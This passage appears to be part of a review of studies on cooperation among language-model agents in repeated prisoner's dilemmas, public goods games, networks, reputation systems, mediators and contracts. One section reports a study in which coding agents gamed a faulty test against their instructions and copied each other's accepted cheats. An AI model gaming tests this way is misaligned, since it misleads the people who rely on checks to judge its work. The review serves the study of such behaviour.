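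The group's average cooperation rate falls even when this protection works perfectly. From round two onward, each of the four tit-for-tat players cooperates with the other three and the defector cooperates with nobody, so 12 of the 20 moves in each round are cooperative. An average of 60 per cent in such a group is therefore not evidence that defection has spread.

This matters for interpreting *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), which used a design close to the one above. Pairs of agents played five rounds with the standard payoffs, in one version with persistent defectors and in another without them. Cooperation and average payoffs differed between the versions through all five rounds, with three different language models. But the averages include the defectors, and a group of tit-for-tat players would also show a lasting gap.

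### When retaliation cannot be targeted

A player can retaliate against a defector alone only if it knows who defected and can treat that partner differently from the others. Some experiments rule out different treatment by making each player choose one move for all its neighbours. The four cooperators can then keep cooperating while the defector collects 200 points (the second row of the table), or defect against everyone and end with 45 points each (the third row). Players face much the same choice with a common pot, and in both cases the others can't tell whether someone is defecting as punishment or out of selfishness.

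Playing anonymous partners does less damage. Suppose the five agents play their ten-round games repeatedly without learning who they are playing. A tit-for-tat player still stops cooperating with the defector in round two of each game. But it doesn't recognise the defector in the next game, so it cooperates again in round one and earns 9 points instead of the 10 it would get by defecting from the start. The defector earns 14 instead of 10.

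The greater danger is a pooled record that shows how often partners defected but not which ones. After one set of games, each tit-for-tat player would see that a quarter of its partners' moves were defections. If all four responded by opening the next set with a defection and then copied their partners as usual, every pair of them would defect for all ten rounds. Each player would gain 1 point against the defector and lose 60 with the other three. Even if only one player in a pair opened with a defection, the two would take turns exploiting each other and earn 25 points each instead of 30.

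The pooled record doesn't justify this caution, so pooled records are dangerous only if players overreact to them. By Embrey and colleagues' formula, cooperating over ten rounds is worthwhile if the chance of meeting a grim-trigger player is above 1 in 17, and here three in four partners are willing to cooperate.

### People who kept cooperating

In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) tested whether cooperation among anonymous people can last much longer than a laboratory session. They recruited participants online and had them play 20 ten-round games a day for 20 weekdays, with a new random partner for each game. The 94 people who completed the experiment played an average of 375 games each. Players earned 5 points for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection, 7 for defecting on a cooperator,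 and 1 for cooperating with a defector.

During the first week, people who had started out cooperating defected in earlier and earlier rounds, as backward induction would predict. After about day seven, the timing of first defections no longer changed significantly from day to day. Overall cooperation stayed above 84 per cent throughout the experiment.

Mao and colleagues credit this to 36 people, whom they call resilient cooperators. These people almost never defected first, even in round ten. They played grim trigger within each game but started afresh with the next partner. From the second day on, they earned less than the other participants. For example, against someone who planned to defect from round nine, a resilient cooperator would earn 44 points and the partner 50.

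The other 58 participants gradually learned to defect before their partners did. Mao and colleagues simulated these players with agents that learn from their opponents' past behaviour and tend to choose the plan with the highest expected score. Without resilient cooperators, the simulated players ended up defecting from round one. When 40 per cent of the population were resilient cooperators, most of the others settled on defecting in one of the last three rounds, and cooperation remained stable for at least 4,000 games.

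In the simulation, cooperation survived if resilient cooperators made up more than about 10 per cent of the population. This figure follows from the payoffs. If everyone except the resilient cooperators defects from the start, a player who cooperates until round ten and then defects scores 52 against a resilient cooperator, compared with 34 for always defecting. Against a defector, the same plan scores 28 instead of 30. The gain of 18 is nine times the loss of 2, so the plan scores higher on average than always defecting if more than one partner in ten is a resilient cooperator.

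Cooperation survived even though one participant defected in every round for the whole month. But this was a mild test of one selfish player's effect. The participants played in two separate groups of roughly fifty, so members of the defector's group would have met the defector only about once every two or three days. In the group of five above, by contrast, a cooperator meets the defector in a quarter of its games.

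The resilient cooperators' motives are also unclear. In a survey after the experiment, some participants mentioned fairness or the other player's welfare, others thought cooperating would benefit them in the long run, and some gave no reason. Participants could also have guessed that they would meet the same people again, which may have encouraged them to cooperate.

### Steadfast cooperators among language models

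Inspired by this experiment, Jung and colleagues tested whether a few steadfast cooperators would make other language-model agents more cooperative. They used the same five small models as in their two-player games. Five copies of a model met in pairs, and all ten pairs played ten rounds. The researchers called this set of games an episode and then repeated it. The agents knew the number of rounds but not who their partners were.

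Jung and colleagues describe the agents' information about earlier episodes as pooled counts of cooperation and defection, but the prompt they print lists the moves of each earlier game round by round, without the partners' names. An agent could therefore have noticed that one of its past partners always defected, but it could not have identified that partner among its current ones.

The researchers told none, two or all five of the agents to act as resilient cooperators. These agents were to cooperate by default, retaliate briefly after a defection (such as by defecting for one round), and then try to restore cooperation. They were also told not to exploit the final rounds.

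These agents were supposed to be more forgiving than the resilient cooperators in the human experiment. An agent that retaliates for one round and then tries again would cooperate in five of ten rounds with an always-defect player. It would earn 5 points and the defector 30, which is what the defector would have earned by cooperating throughout. Against tit-for-tat, the same defector would earn 14. However, Jung and colleagues added cooperators to a group but never an always-defect player, so their experiment doesn't show how a defector would affect the group.

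For agents without the instruction, the table compares groups that had two steadfast cooperators with groups that had none. For steadfast cooperators, it compares those mixed groups with groups in which all five agents had the instruction. Changes in cooperation are in percentage points. Changes in the first defection are in rounds, and a negative number means it came earlier.

| Model | Other agents: cooperation | Other agents: first defection | Steadfast cooperators: cooperation | Steadfast cooperators: first defection |
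|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +14.2 | +1.3 | −3.5 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | +11.8 | +0.5 | −19.0 | −3.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | +0.9 | 0.0 | −12.1 | −3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −8.9 | −2.9 | −23.5 | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −11.5 | 0.0 | −5.7 | −1.8 |

On average, steadfast cooperators raised cooperation among the other agents by 9 points for the three reasoning models and lowered it by 10 points for the two instruction-tuned models, Gemma and Llama. Jung and colleagues conclude that cooperators help only in the reasoning group. But the benefit came from the two reasoning models built on Qwen, since the third, Olmo, hardly changed.

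Even for those two, cooperation may not have spread. In a mixed group, an agent without the instruction has four partners, two of whom are steadfast cooperators. If Qwen3 cooperated 28 points more with the steadfast cooperators and no more than before with the others, its average would rise by the 14 points in the table. That would be ordinary reciprocity within each game. The researchers would need to report how often the other agents cooperated among themselves to show that the steadfast cooperators had a wider influence.

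With all five models, the steadfast cooperators cooperated less in mixed groups. This is the closest the experiment comes to showing how less cooperative partners affect cooperators. Cooperation among Gemma's steadfast cooperators fell by 23.5 points, and they first defected more than six rounds earlier. Some decline was to be expected because the instruction allowed them to retaliate, but a fall this large suggests that the instruction didn't make Gemma very steadfast.

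Jung and colleagues recorded the round of each agent's first defection because, among people who follow threshold strategies, it shows when cooperation ended. But language models often defect once and then cooperate again. In a ten-round game, an agent that defects only in round two would seem less cooperative on this measure than one that defects from round six onward, even though the first agent cooperates in nine rounds and the second in five. For Llama, cooperation fell by 11.5 points while the average round of first defection did not change. The researchers had also hoped to test whether agents were learning backward induction by checking if first defections came earlier from one episode to the next, but the measure was too noisy to show this clearly.

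The reminder about the total score also made Qwen3 more cooperative in mixed groups, as it had with generous programs, and delayed its first defections. The effect on Llama was weaker and less consistent.

### Hundreds of agents with one move each

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) made each agent play the same move against all its neighbours, so it could not retaliate against just one of them. They copied two networks from an earlier experiment with people, a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each and a network of 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In each round, an agent saw its neighbours' last choices and earnings, then chose green (cooperate) or brown (defect). The prompt described the number of rounds as undetermined, so endgame defection should not have affected the results.

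This game's payoffs are unusual for a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators each get 7 points, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 10. A player facing a defector gets nothing, whether it cooperates or defects. In the standard game, cooperating with a defector scores one point less than defecting. A player with three cooperating neighbours earns 21 points by cooperating and 30 by defecting, no matter how many of its other neighbours defect. So if agents stop cooperating after a neighbour defects, they may be punishing it, imitating it, or taking the extra points from their cooperative neighbours, but they aren't protecting their own scores from the defector.

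The researchers tested nine open models on the grid, found very different levels of cooperation, and chose a version of Llama 4 for the main study because its average was closest to people's. On the grid, people cooperated 36.8 per cent of the time and the Llama agents 29.1 per cent. On the other network, the rates were 40.5 and 31.4 per cent. In both groups, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and the shape of the network made little difference. Since the researchers chose the model for its match to the human average, the similar averages are weak evidence that it plays like a person.

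The Llama agents responded to their neighbours differently from people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues calculated how likely a player was to cooperate, given its own last move and the share of its neighbours who had just cooperated. Among people, this probability changed roughly in a straight line as that share rose. On the grid, the agents' probabilities typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points after the agent had cooperated and 24 points after it had defected. After a defection, the neighbours' cooperation also had the opposite effect on agents from its effect on people. People differed from one another much more than the agents did.

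These results affect how to interpret a decline in average cooperation in a group with one selfish agent. Among people, the decline often comes from conditional cooperators losing patience, but among language models it can come from quite different responses.

Some participants in the original experiment may have played without any strategy, so the researchers replaced 20 per cent of the agents with players who chose at random. On the grid, the typical difference after cooperation fell from 40 points to about 26, which is still large. The researchers chose 20 per cent because the average cooperation rate then followed people's round-to-round changes most closely. But the rate itself was closest to people's with 60 per cent random players, and the pattern of responses after cooperation was closest with 90 per cent. Since that pattern fits best when almost all the players are random, the random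 players are probably masking Llama's responses rather than making the group behave more like people.

The random players also tell us little about selfishness. They cooperated half the time, so they were more cooperative than the agents they replaced.

### A separate move for each neighbour

In *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025), agents could treat each neighbour differently but also received information about their neighbours as a group. Fifty agents running on the small model Llama 3.2 3B played 20 rounds with each of their neighbours for the standard payoffs. Each agent had one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, and its prompt included its past moves with that neighbour, the neighbour's personality type, and the share of all its neighbours that had cooperated in the previous round.

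Qiu compared regular, "small-world" and "scale-free" networks. In the regular network, every agent had four neighbours. In the small-world networks, random long-distance links replaced some of the local ones. In the scale-free network, a few agents, called hubs, had many more links than the rest. The table shows the percentage of interactions in which both linked agents cooperated, with and without the summary of neighbours' behaviour. The last column gives the clustering coefficient, which measures how often an agent's neighbours are linked to each other.

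| Network | With summary | Without summary | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 47.8 | 24.2 | 0.090 |
| Small-world, few links replaced | 45.6 | 24.6 | 0.343 |
| Small-world, half the links replaced | 36.7 | 24.8 | 0.138 |
| Scale-free | 42.0 | 23.4 | 0.261 |

Qiu argues that tight clusters protect cooperators in the regular network, while long-distance links act as "vectors of exploitation" that let defection reach them. But the regular network had the lowest clustering of the four, so clustering can't explain why it did best. The ranking is fairly consistent, since the regular network also came first in two repetitions with new random networks and in networks of 100 and 300 agents. Adding more long-distance links had a less consistent effect. With 300 agents, the two small-world networks had almost the same cooperation rate, 49.8 and 49.5 per cent.

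The summary of neighbours' behaviour affected cooperation far more than the shape of the network did. Without the summary, both agents cooperated on about 24 per cent of links in every network, and with it this rose to between 37 and 48 per cent. The 24 per cent figure is what one would expect from unconnected two-player games, because agents in Qiu's two-player tests cooperated 49 per cent of the time, and two such agents acting independently would both cooperate in 24 per cent of rounds.

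These agents also seem to have retaliated little. When Qiu removed the record of past moves from the two-player games, average cooperation stayed at 49 per cent. Agents in the networks were therefore probably going along with what most of their neighbours were doing, which can spread cooperation as well as defection.

Qiu's test of hubs, the agents with the most links, comes closest to showing what a few selfish agents can do. In the scale-free network, Qiu gave the five hubs either a personality that values harmony or one that is confident and goal-oriented. Mutual cooperation was 67.5 per cent with the harmony-valuing hubs and 28.0 per cent with the confident, goal-oriented ones, compared with 43.8 per cent when hubs had random personalities.

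Part of this effect is direct, because hubs have many links and a link can't show mutual cooperation if the hub on it defects. The neighbours may also have been responding to the hubs' personality labels, which they could see before the first move. In another test, agents with no personality of their own cooperated more with some personality types than with others. Hiding the labels and counting only the links between agents that weren't hubs would separate these effects better.

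*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* also simulated 50 agents, but ran them on GPT-4o, and found that scale-free networks did best. The agents' strategies were written instructions, which the researchers copied and altered over 100 generations. Cooperation fluctuated wildly when every agent was linked to every other, or when all links ran through one central agent. This ranking differs from Qiu's, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because strategies here changed between generations, whereas Qiu's agents kept the same personalities and reacted to their neighbours.

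### Retaliation and imitation

One defection can lead to others through retaliation, where an agent defects against the partner who defected, or through imitation, where an agent copies the defection and may use it against anyone. Both produce the same moves in a two-player game, but they differ when several agents play separate two-player games. If A defects on B, a retaliating B defects only on A, while an imitating B may also defect on C, even though C has not defected.

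A direct test would put an always-defect player among four language models and count how often the four cooperate with each other. If this rate stayed the same, the models would be retaliating against the defector alone. If it fell, they would either be imitating the defector or have grown suspicious of everyone. Letting some agents watch the defector's games without playing against it would help separate imitation from suspicion, especially if the watchers knew that their own partners had always cooperated.

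Agents may also copy whoever earns the most, in which case the behaviour that spreads depends on whether retaliation targets only the defector. In the group of five, the tit-for-tat players each finish with 99 points and the defector with 56, so copying the highest earner at the end would spread tit-for-tat. Copying the highest earner after one or two rounds would spread defection, because the defector leads 20 to 9 after the first round and 24 to 19 after the second. The tit-for-tat players overtake it in the third, 29 to 28. If the other four instead cooperate unconditionally, or retaliate by defecting against everyone, the defector stays ahead to the end.

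A free rider in a public goods game also earns more than the contributors in its own group, so selfishness should spread when agents copy successful strategies. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) studied three group games in which successful strategies spread through the population. Selfish strategies took over in all three games when groups had 64 members, but competition between groups preserved some cooperation in two of the games when groups had four.

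The clearest evidence of imitation comes from a setting where agents have no reason to retaliate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a particular test. An agent could submit a correct solution and fail, report the problem, or cheat by making the faulty test pass. One agent's cheating took nothing from the others, so they had no cause to punish it by cheating too.

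In the largest experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents running on an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent saw the code that its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that cheated every time and 64 that were always honest. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of the remaining agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Across the experiment, agents cheated 44 per cent of the time when they had a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent of the time when they did not.

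The planted cheater can't have caused all of this. In a network with 191 agents that weren't planted, 11 per cent is about 21 cheaters, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at least 15 of the 21 must have started without seeing its code. They may have cheated because they saw honest teammates fail the faulty test. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14 per cent of agents who saw six such failures cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. The outcome also depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents who worked on a second problem in the network experiment cheated.

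In smaller teams that shared a record of each other's past submissions, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Vaid found stronger evidence that agents copy each other by varying the number of accepted cheats in the record. Adding one accepted cheat to a record that had none raised cheating by gpt-5.6-luna from 44 to 96 per cent. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one.

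Vaid offers two possible explanations, that the agent takes the accepted cheat as permission or that it simply learns from it a method that works. In the prisoner's dilemma, no agent needs to be shown how to defect, so if the cheats spread mainly as a method, defection need not spread in the same way. If they spread as permission, a defector who goes unpunished could have a similar effect on agents who see it.

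Retaliation could then help in a second way, by showing onlookers that defection isn't acceptable. Vaid's results suggest that such signals work, though imperfectly. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In the networks, warnings from the honest agents kept cheating at 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without them.

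How easily bad behaviour spreads also depends on the model. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's rate of cheating from 9 to 86 per cent, and that of gpt-5.6-terra, another OpenAI model, from 17 to 58 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where the record contained an accepted cheat.

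## Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts compared

A reminder about the total score, or an instruction to cooperate steadfastly, helps only if whoever deploys the agent includes it. Changing the rules of the game can make cooperation worthwhile even for agents that care only about their own points. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four such changes, called cooperation mechanisms, across six models and four games.

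The models played four games: a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 3, 0 and 1, a three-player public goods game, and the traveler's dilemma and trust game that Liu and colleagues also used. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points, and the options had neutral labels. Every combination of models played three times. Without a mechanism, five of the six models nearly always defected, including two without built-in reasoning. The sixth, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

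### How each mechanism makes cooperation pay

**Repetition** keeps the same players together. After each round there was an 80 per cent chance of another, and the prompt showed the previous three rounds. A player who defects on a cooperator gains 1 point once and risks losing 1 point in each later round, with four later rounds on average. The models never knew which round was the last, so the results don't carry over to a ten-round game with a known end.

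Under **reputation**, each player gets a new random partner every round and sees what that partner did in its last three rounds. A player that defects can expect its next partner to punish it. Because a defection on a partner's record may itself have been a punishment, a fuller version also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners.

A **mediator** is a program that plays for anyone who delegates to it. It counts the players who have delegated and makes the same move for all of them, following a plan that everyone can read. Suppose the plan is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. In the game with payoffs 3, 5, 0 and 1, a player's points are then:

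| | Opponent delegates | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player delegates** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Player cooperates** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns 2 points more when the opponent delegates too.

A **contract** requires players to transfer points depending on their moves. Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects gives the other 3 points. If both defect, the transfers cancel out.

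| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Player defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Defecting on a cooperator used to gain 2 points and now loses 1. Any payment above 2 points would make cooperation the better choice whatever the opponent does.

Mediators and contracts don't rely on future rounds, so they would work in a single game or in the last round of ten, where repetition and reputation can't deter defection because there are no later rounds in which to punish it.

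The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, all players voted, and the game used the proposal with the most approvals. Players then decided whether to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract, which took effect only if everyone signed. Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can sustain cooperation among self-interested players. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the proof doesn't predict what the models will do.

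### What the six models earned

The table puts the four games on a common scale, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. Each figure averages a model's results over all its opponents.

| Mechanism | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
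| None | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that contracts and mediators work best, but the ranking varies a good deal between games when their averages are converted to the same scale.

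| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition did nearly as well as the mediator and the contract, and in the trust game it did best. It fell far behind in the public goods game, where players can't retaliate against a single member of the group. It also did badly in the traveler's dilemma, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often undercut their partner in the first round.

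Nearly all of the contract's lead over the mediator comes from the public goods game. Contracts suited that game, since 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the money, whatever the others did. They worked less well in the trust game, where the two players have different payoffs and most models' proposals made cooperation stable only 50 to 67 per cent of the time. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) also reports that agents do poorly when the players' positions are unequal.

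Contracts can also move points from one player to another, which is how both versions of Gemini scored above 1. Claude lost points this way. In the public goods game with contracts, it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed, though this figure varied widely between runs.

### Why cooperation weakened when partners changed

Under the reputation mechanism, the models punished defectors but did little to reward cooperators. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. In their written reasons, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other player in 58 per cent of decisions and never mentioned returning a favour.

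This combination lets one defection spread. A player who punishes a defector gets a defection on its own record, so its next partner may punish it too. The fuller record should have prevented this by showing whom the player had punished, but the models cooperated even less when they had it. They may have had trouble following the nested histories.

Reputation also seemed to work better when the game was less likely to continue, the opposite of what theory predicts. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff was 1.54 points with a 70 per cent chance of another round, 1.41 with 80 per cent, and 1.32 with 90 per cent. The scoring method may explain this. The researchers ran a fixed number of rounds and gave later ones less weight, to reflect the chance that the game would have ended by then. The first round therefore counts for about 30 per cent of the score when the chance of continuing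 is 70 per cent, but only 10 to 13 per cent when it is 90 per cent. If cooperation fades over time, the score will be lower in the 90 per cent case even if the models play identically.

### Models that didn't use the mediator

GPT-4o and Qwen did not consistently delegate to the mediator. In some cases GPT-4o identified delegating as the best choice but then submitted a random mix of options to "stay unpredictable". GPT-4o averaged 1.31 points in the prisoner's dilemma with a mediator, while Claude averaged 2.08. Mutual cooperation gives each player only 2 points, so some of Claude's opponents must have cooperated while Claude, or the mediator playing for it, defected.

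One unreliable player does more damage in a larger group if the mediator cooperates only when everyone delegates. When six models play in every possible combination, 56 per cent of pairs and 70 per cent of groups of three include GPT-4o or Qwen. This may partly explain why mediators did worse in the public goods game.

The models also designed some mediators badly. An example mediator in the paper's prompts cooperates even when only one player delegates, so the other player could exploit it by defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators made it stable for both players to delegate. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games.

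### A reputation system that lets agents choose partners

Reputation worked much better in an experiment where agents could avoid partners they didn't trust. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, had 20 GPT-4o mini agents play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 5, 0 and 1. Ten agents were told to be self-interested and ten to be altruistic. After each encounter, an agent described its partner in writing, rated it from −1 to 1, and decided whether to stay connected to it. It could also gossip about the partner to other agents.

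| Version | Cooperation in the last five rounds (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 93 |
| Without gossip | 90 |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46 |
| Neither | 9 |

Without reputations or gossip, even the altruistic agents had mostly stopped cooperating. If the self-interested agents never cooperated, the altruistic ones cooperated only 18 per cent of the time. The full system also raised cooperation from 10 to 95 per cent with a Qwen model and from 25 to 95 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

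In Ren and colleagues' study, the system mainly changed how selfish agents behaved. Half the agents were told to be selfish, yet the overall cooperation rate was 93 per cent. If all agents played equally often, the selfish ones must have cooperated at least 86 per cent of the time. Ren and colleagues emphasise that cooperators formed clusters and cut off defectors, but isolating defectors can't account for such a high rate.

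The agents may have cooperated to keep their partners, as the theory of reputation predicts. But each agent also had to describe its own reputation, which may have prompted it to behave well. The version without reputations removed both these self-descriptions and the agents' ratings of others, so comparing the two versions can't distinguish between these explanations.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, object that a system with built-in altruistic agents doesn't show what self-interested agents would do. They tested gossip among only self-interested agents, in games where one player pays a cost to give another a larger benefit and no two players meet twice. Gossip raised cooperation, and the agents gradually stopped helping persistent defectors.

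Zhu and colleagues also proved two limits on reputation in this game. If the number of rounds is known, backward induction leads self-interested players to defect throughout, even when everyone can see every move. They also defect throughout if the game has no end but only the two players involved see each move. With public reports and no known end, cooperation can last if the value players place on the next round, relative to the current one, is at least the cost of helping divided by its benefit.

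### When users copy the better-paid agents

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users switch to models that earn more. All models started with equal shares, and each share grew or shrank over 1,000 steps according to the model's measured payoffs. The table gives the population's average on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Mechanism | At the start | After selection |
|---|---|---|
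| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, selection drove out GPT-4o and other more cooperative models, because defectors earned more by exploiting them. With a mechanism, it favoured models that cooperated reliably with each other. The averages rose because models that used the mechanisms badly, including GPT-4o, lost their share of the population, not because any model learned during the simulation.

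Selection can favour cooperation without a mediator or contract if players can retaliate against one opponent at a time. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for two-player games of 1,000 rounds. When GPT-4o's aggressive strategies played its cooperative ones, the aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 points a round and the cooperative ones 1.55. Cooperative strategies averaged 3.00 against each other, and aggressive ones averaged 1.81 against each other. If the neutral strategies are left out, cooperative strategies earn more overall than aggressive ones once they make up about 22 per cent of the population. For Claude's strategies, the threshold is about 9 per cent.

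Large anonymous groups are much less favourable to cooperation. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, three small commercial models wrote selfish and collective strategies for 20-round games, then turned them into code. Players saw how many others had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones. In a simulated population of 512 users, users then copied the model and attitude of higher-scoring users. The table shows the share of users with a collective attitude at the end, followed by welfare on a scale from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

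| Game | Groups of 4: collective, welfare | Groups of 64: collective, welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 40%, 65% | 11%, 4% |
| Avoiding a disaster if at least half cooperate | 18%, 57% | 9%, 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56%, 91% | 19%, 15% |

In the public goods game, agents in the larger group also had less incentive to contribute. The multiplier was 2 for both sizes, so a contributor got back half of each point in a group of four but only a thirty-second in a group of 64. The net loss per point contributed therefore rose from 0.5 to 0.97.

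A group can keep cooperating despite a selfish member, but selection can still favour selfishness. In the public goods game, Claude's most typical collective strategy cooperates if at least half of the other players cooperated in the previous round. With one free rider in a group of four, each of the other three sees that two of its three co-players cooperated, so it keeps cooperating. These three earn 1.5 points each, more than the 1 point they would get if nobody contributed. But the free rider earns 2.5, so users who copy the highest earner will adopt its selfish strategy.

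The known number of rounds also affected the strategies. When the researchers ran them through every possible history of a seven-round game, the selfish strategies of all three models almost always defected in the last round. Of the collective strategies, only Gemini's strongly tended to do the same, and only in two of the three games. One of GPT's selfish strategies is also stricter in the second-to-last round, cooperating only if everyone else cooperated in the previous two rounds. But it allows cooperation in the middle of the game, so it doesn't follow backward induction all the way to the start.

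### One determined defector

The mechanisms make defection unprofitable, which won't deter an agent that defects whatever it earns, but they can limit the harm it does. Suppose again that each of five agents plays ten rounds with each of the others for the standard payoffs, and that one of them always defects. The table assumes that the other four use the mediator and contract described above and defect against any agent that won't sign.

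| Arrangement in each two-player game | Each of the four | Always-defect player |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition, with tit-for-tat | 99 | 56 |
| Mediator, which the defector doesn't use | 100 | 40 |
| Contract, which the defector refuses to sign | 100 | 40 |
| Contract, which the defector signs | 120 | 80 |

Against the defector, the mediator does only slightly better than tit-for-tat, because it avoids just one bad round. It helps more by preventing endgame defection among the other four agents. A defector that signs the contract compensates its partners fully, so they earn as much as if it had cooperated. With reputation, the outcome depends on whether partners can refuse to play. If they can't, they can still defect from the first round against a known defector.

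Each mechanism also needs certain conditions, which the experiments mostly provided automatically.

| Mechanism | Identity | Monitoring | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Players recognise a partner from round to round | Each sees the other's moves | The players retaliate themselves |
| Reputation | Players keep one name with all partners | Players can trust reports of games they did not see | Others punish or avoid defectors |
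| Mediator | No lasting identity needed | The mediator knows who has delegated | Players can't take back a delegated move |
| Contract | The enforcer can find whoever signed | The enforcer can verify each move | The enforcer can collect payments |

A defector that can return under a new name escapes both repetition and reputation, and can exploit a new cooperator each time. Reputation can also fail when players have seen different things about each other. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work in which this made well-known reputation rules unstable. Contracts require an outside authority that knows what the agents agreed to. In the tests by Tewolde and colleagues, the program added the payments to the scores, so no agent could sign and then refuse to pay.

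In a game with a common pot, one determined defector can do much more harm, even with a mediator or contract. If the contract needs every player's signature, one player can cancel it for everyone by refusing to sign. A mediator could still contribute on behalf of the players who delegate to it. But in the three-player game of Tewolde and colleagues, two contributors would earn 1 point each, the same as if nobody contributed, while the defector would earn 2.

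Letting members fine a free rider directly would avoid this problem, because they could punish one player without withholding cooperation from the rest. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combined fines that also reduce the punisher's payoff with a rule that lets members copy those with higher payoffs. It first tested this design with simple rule-following programs that shared a renewable resource. Cooperation faded after the researchers switched off the fines in round 15, even though the programs could still copy each other.
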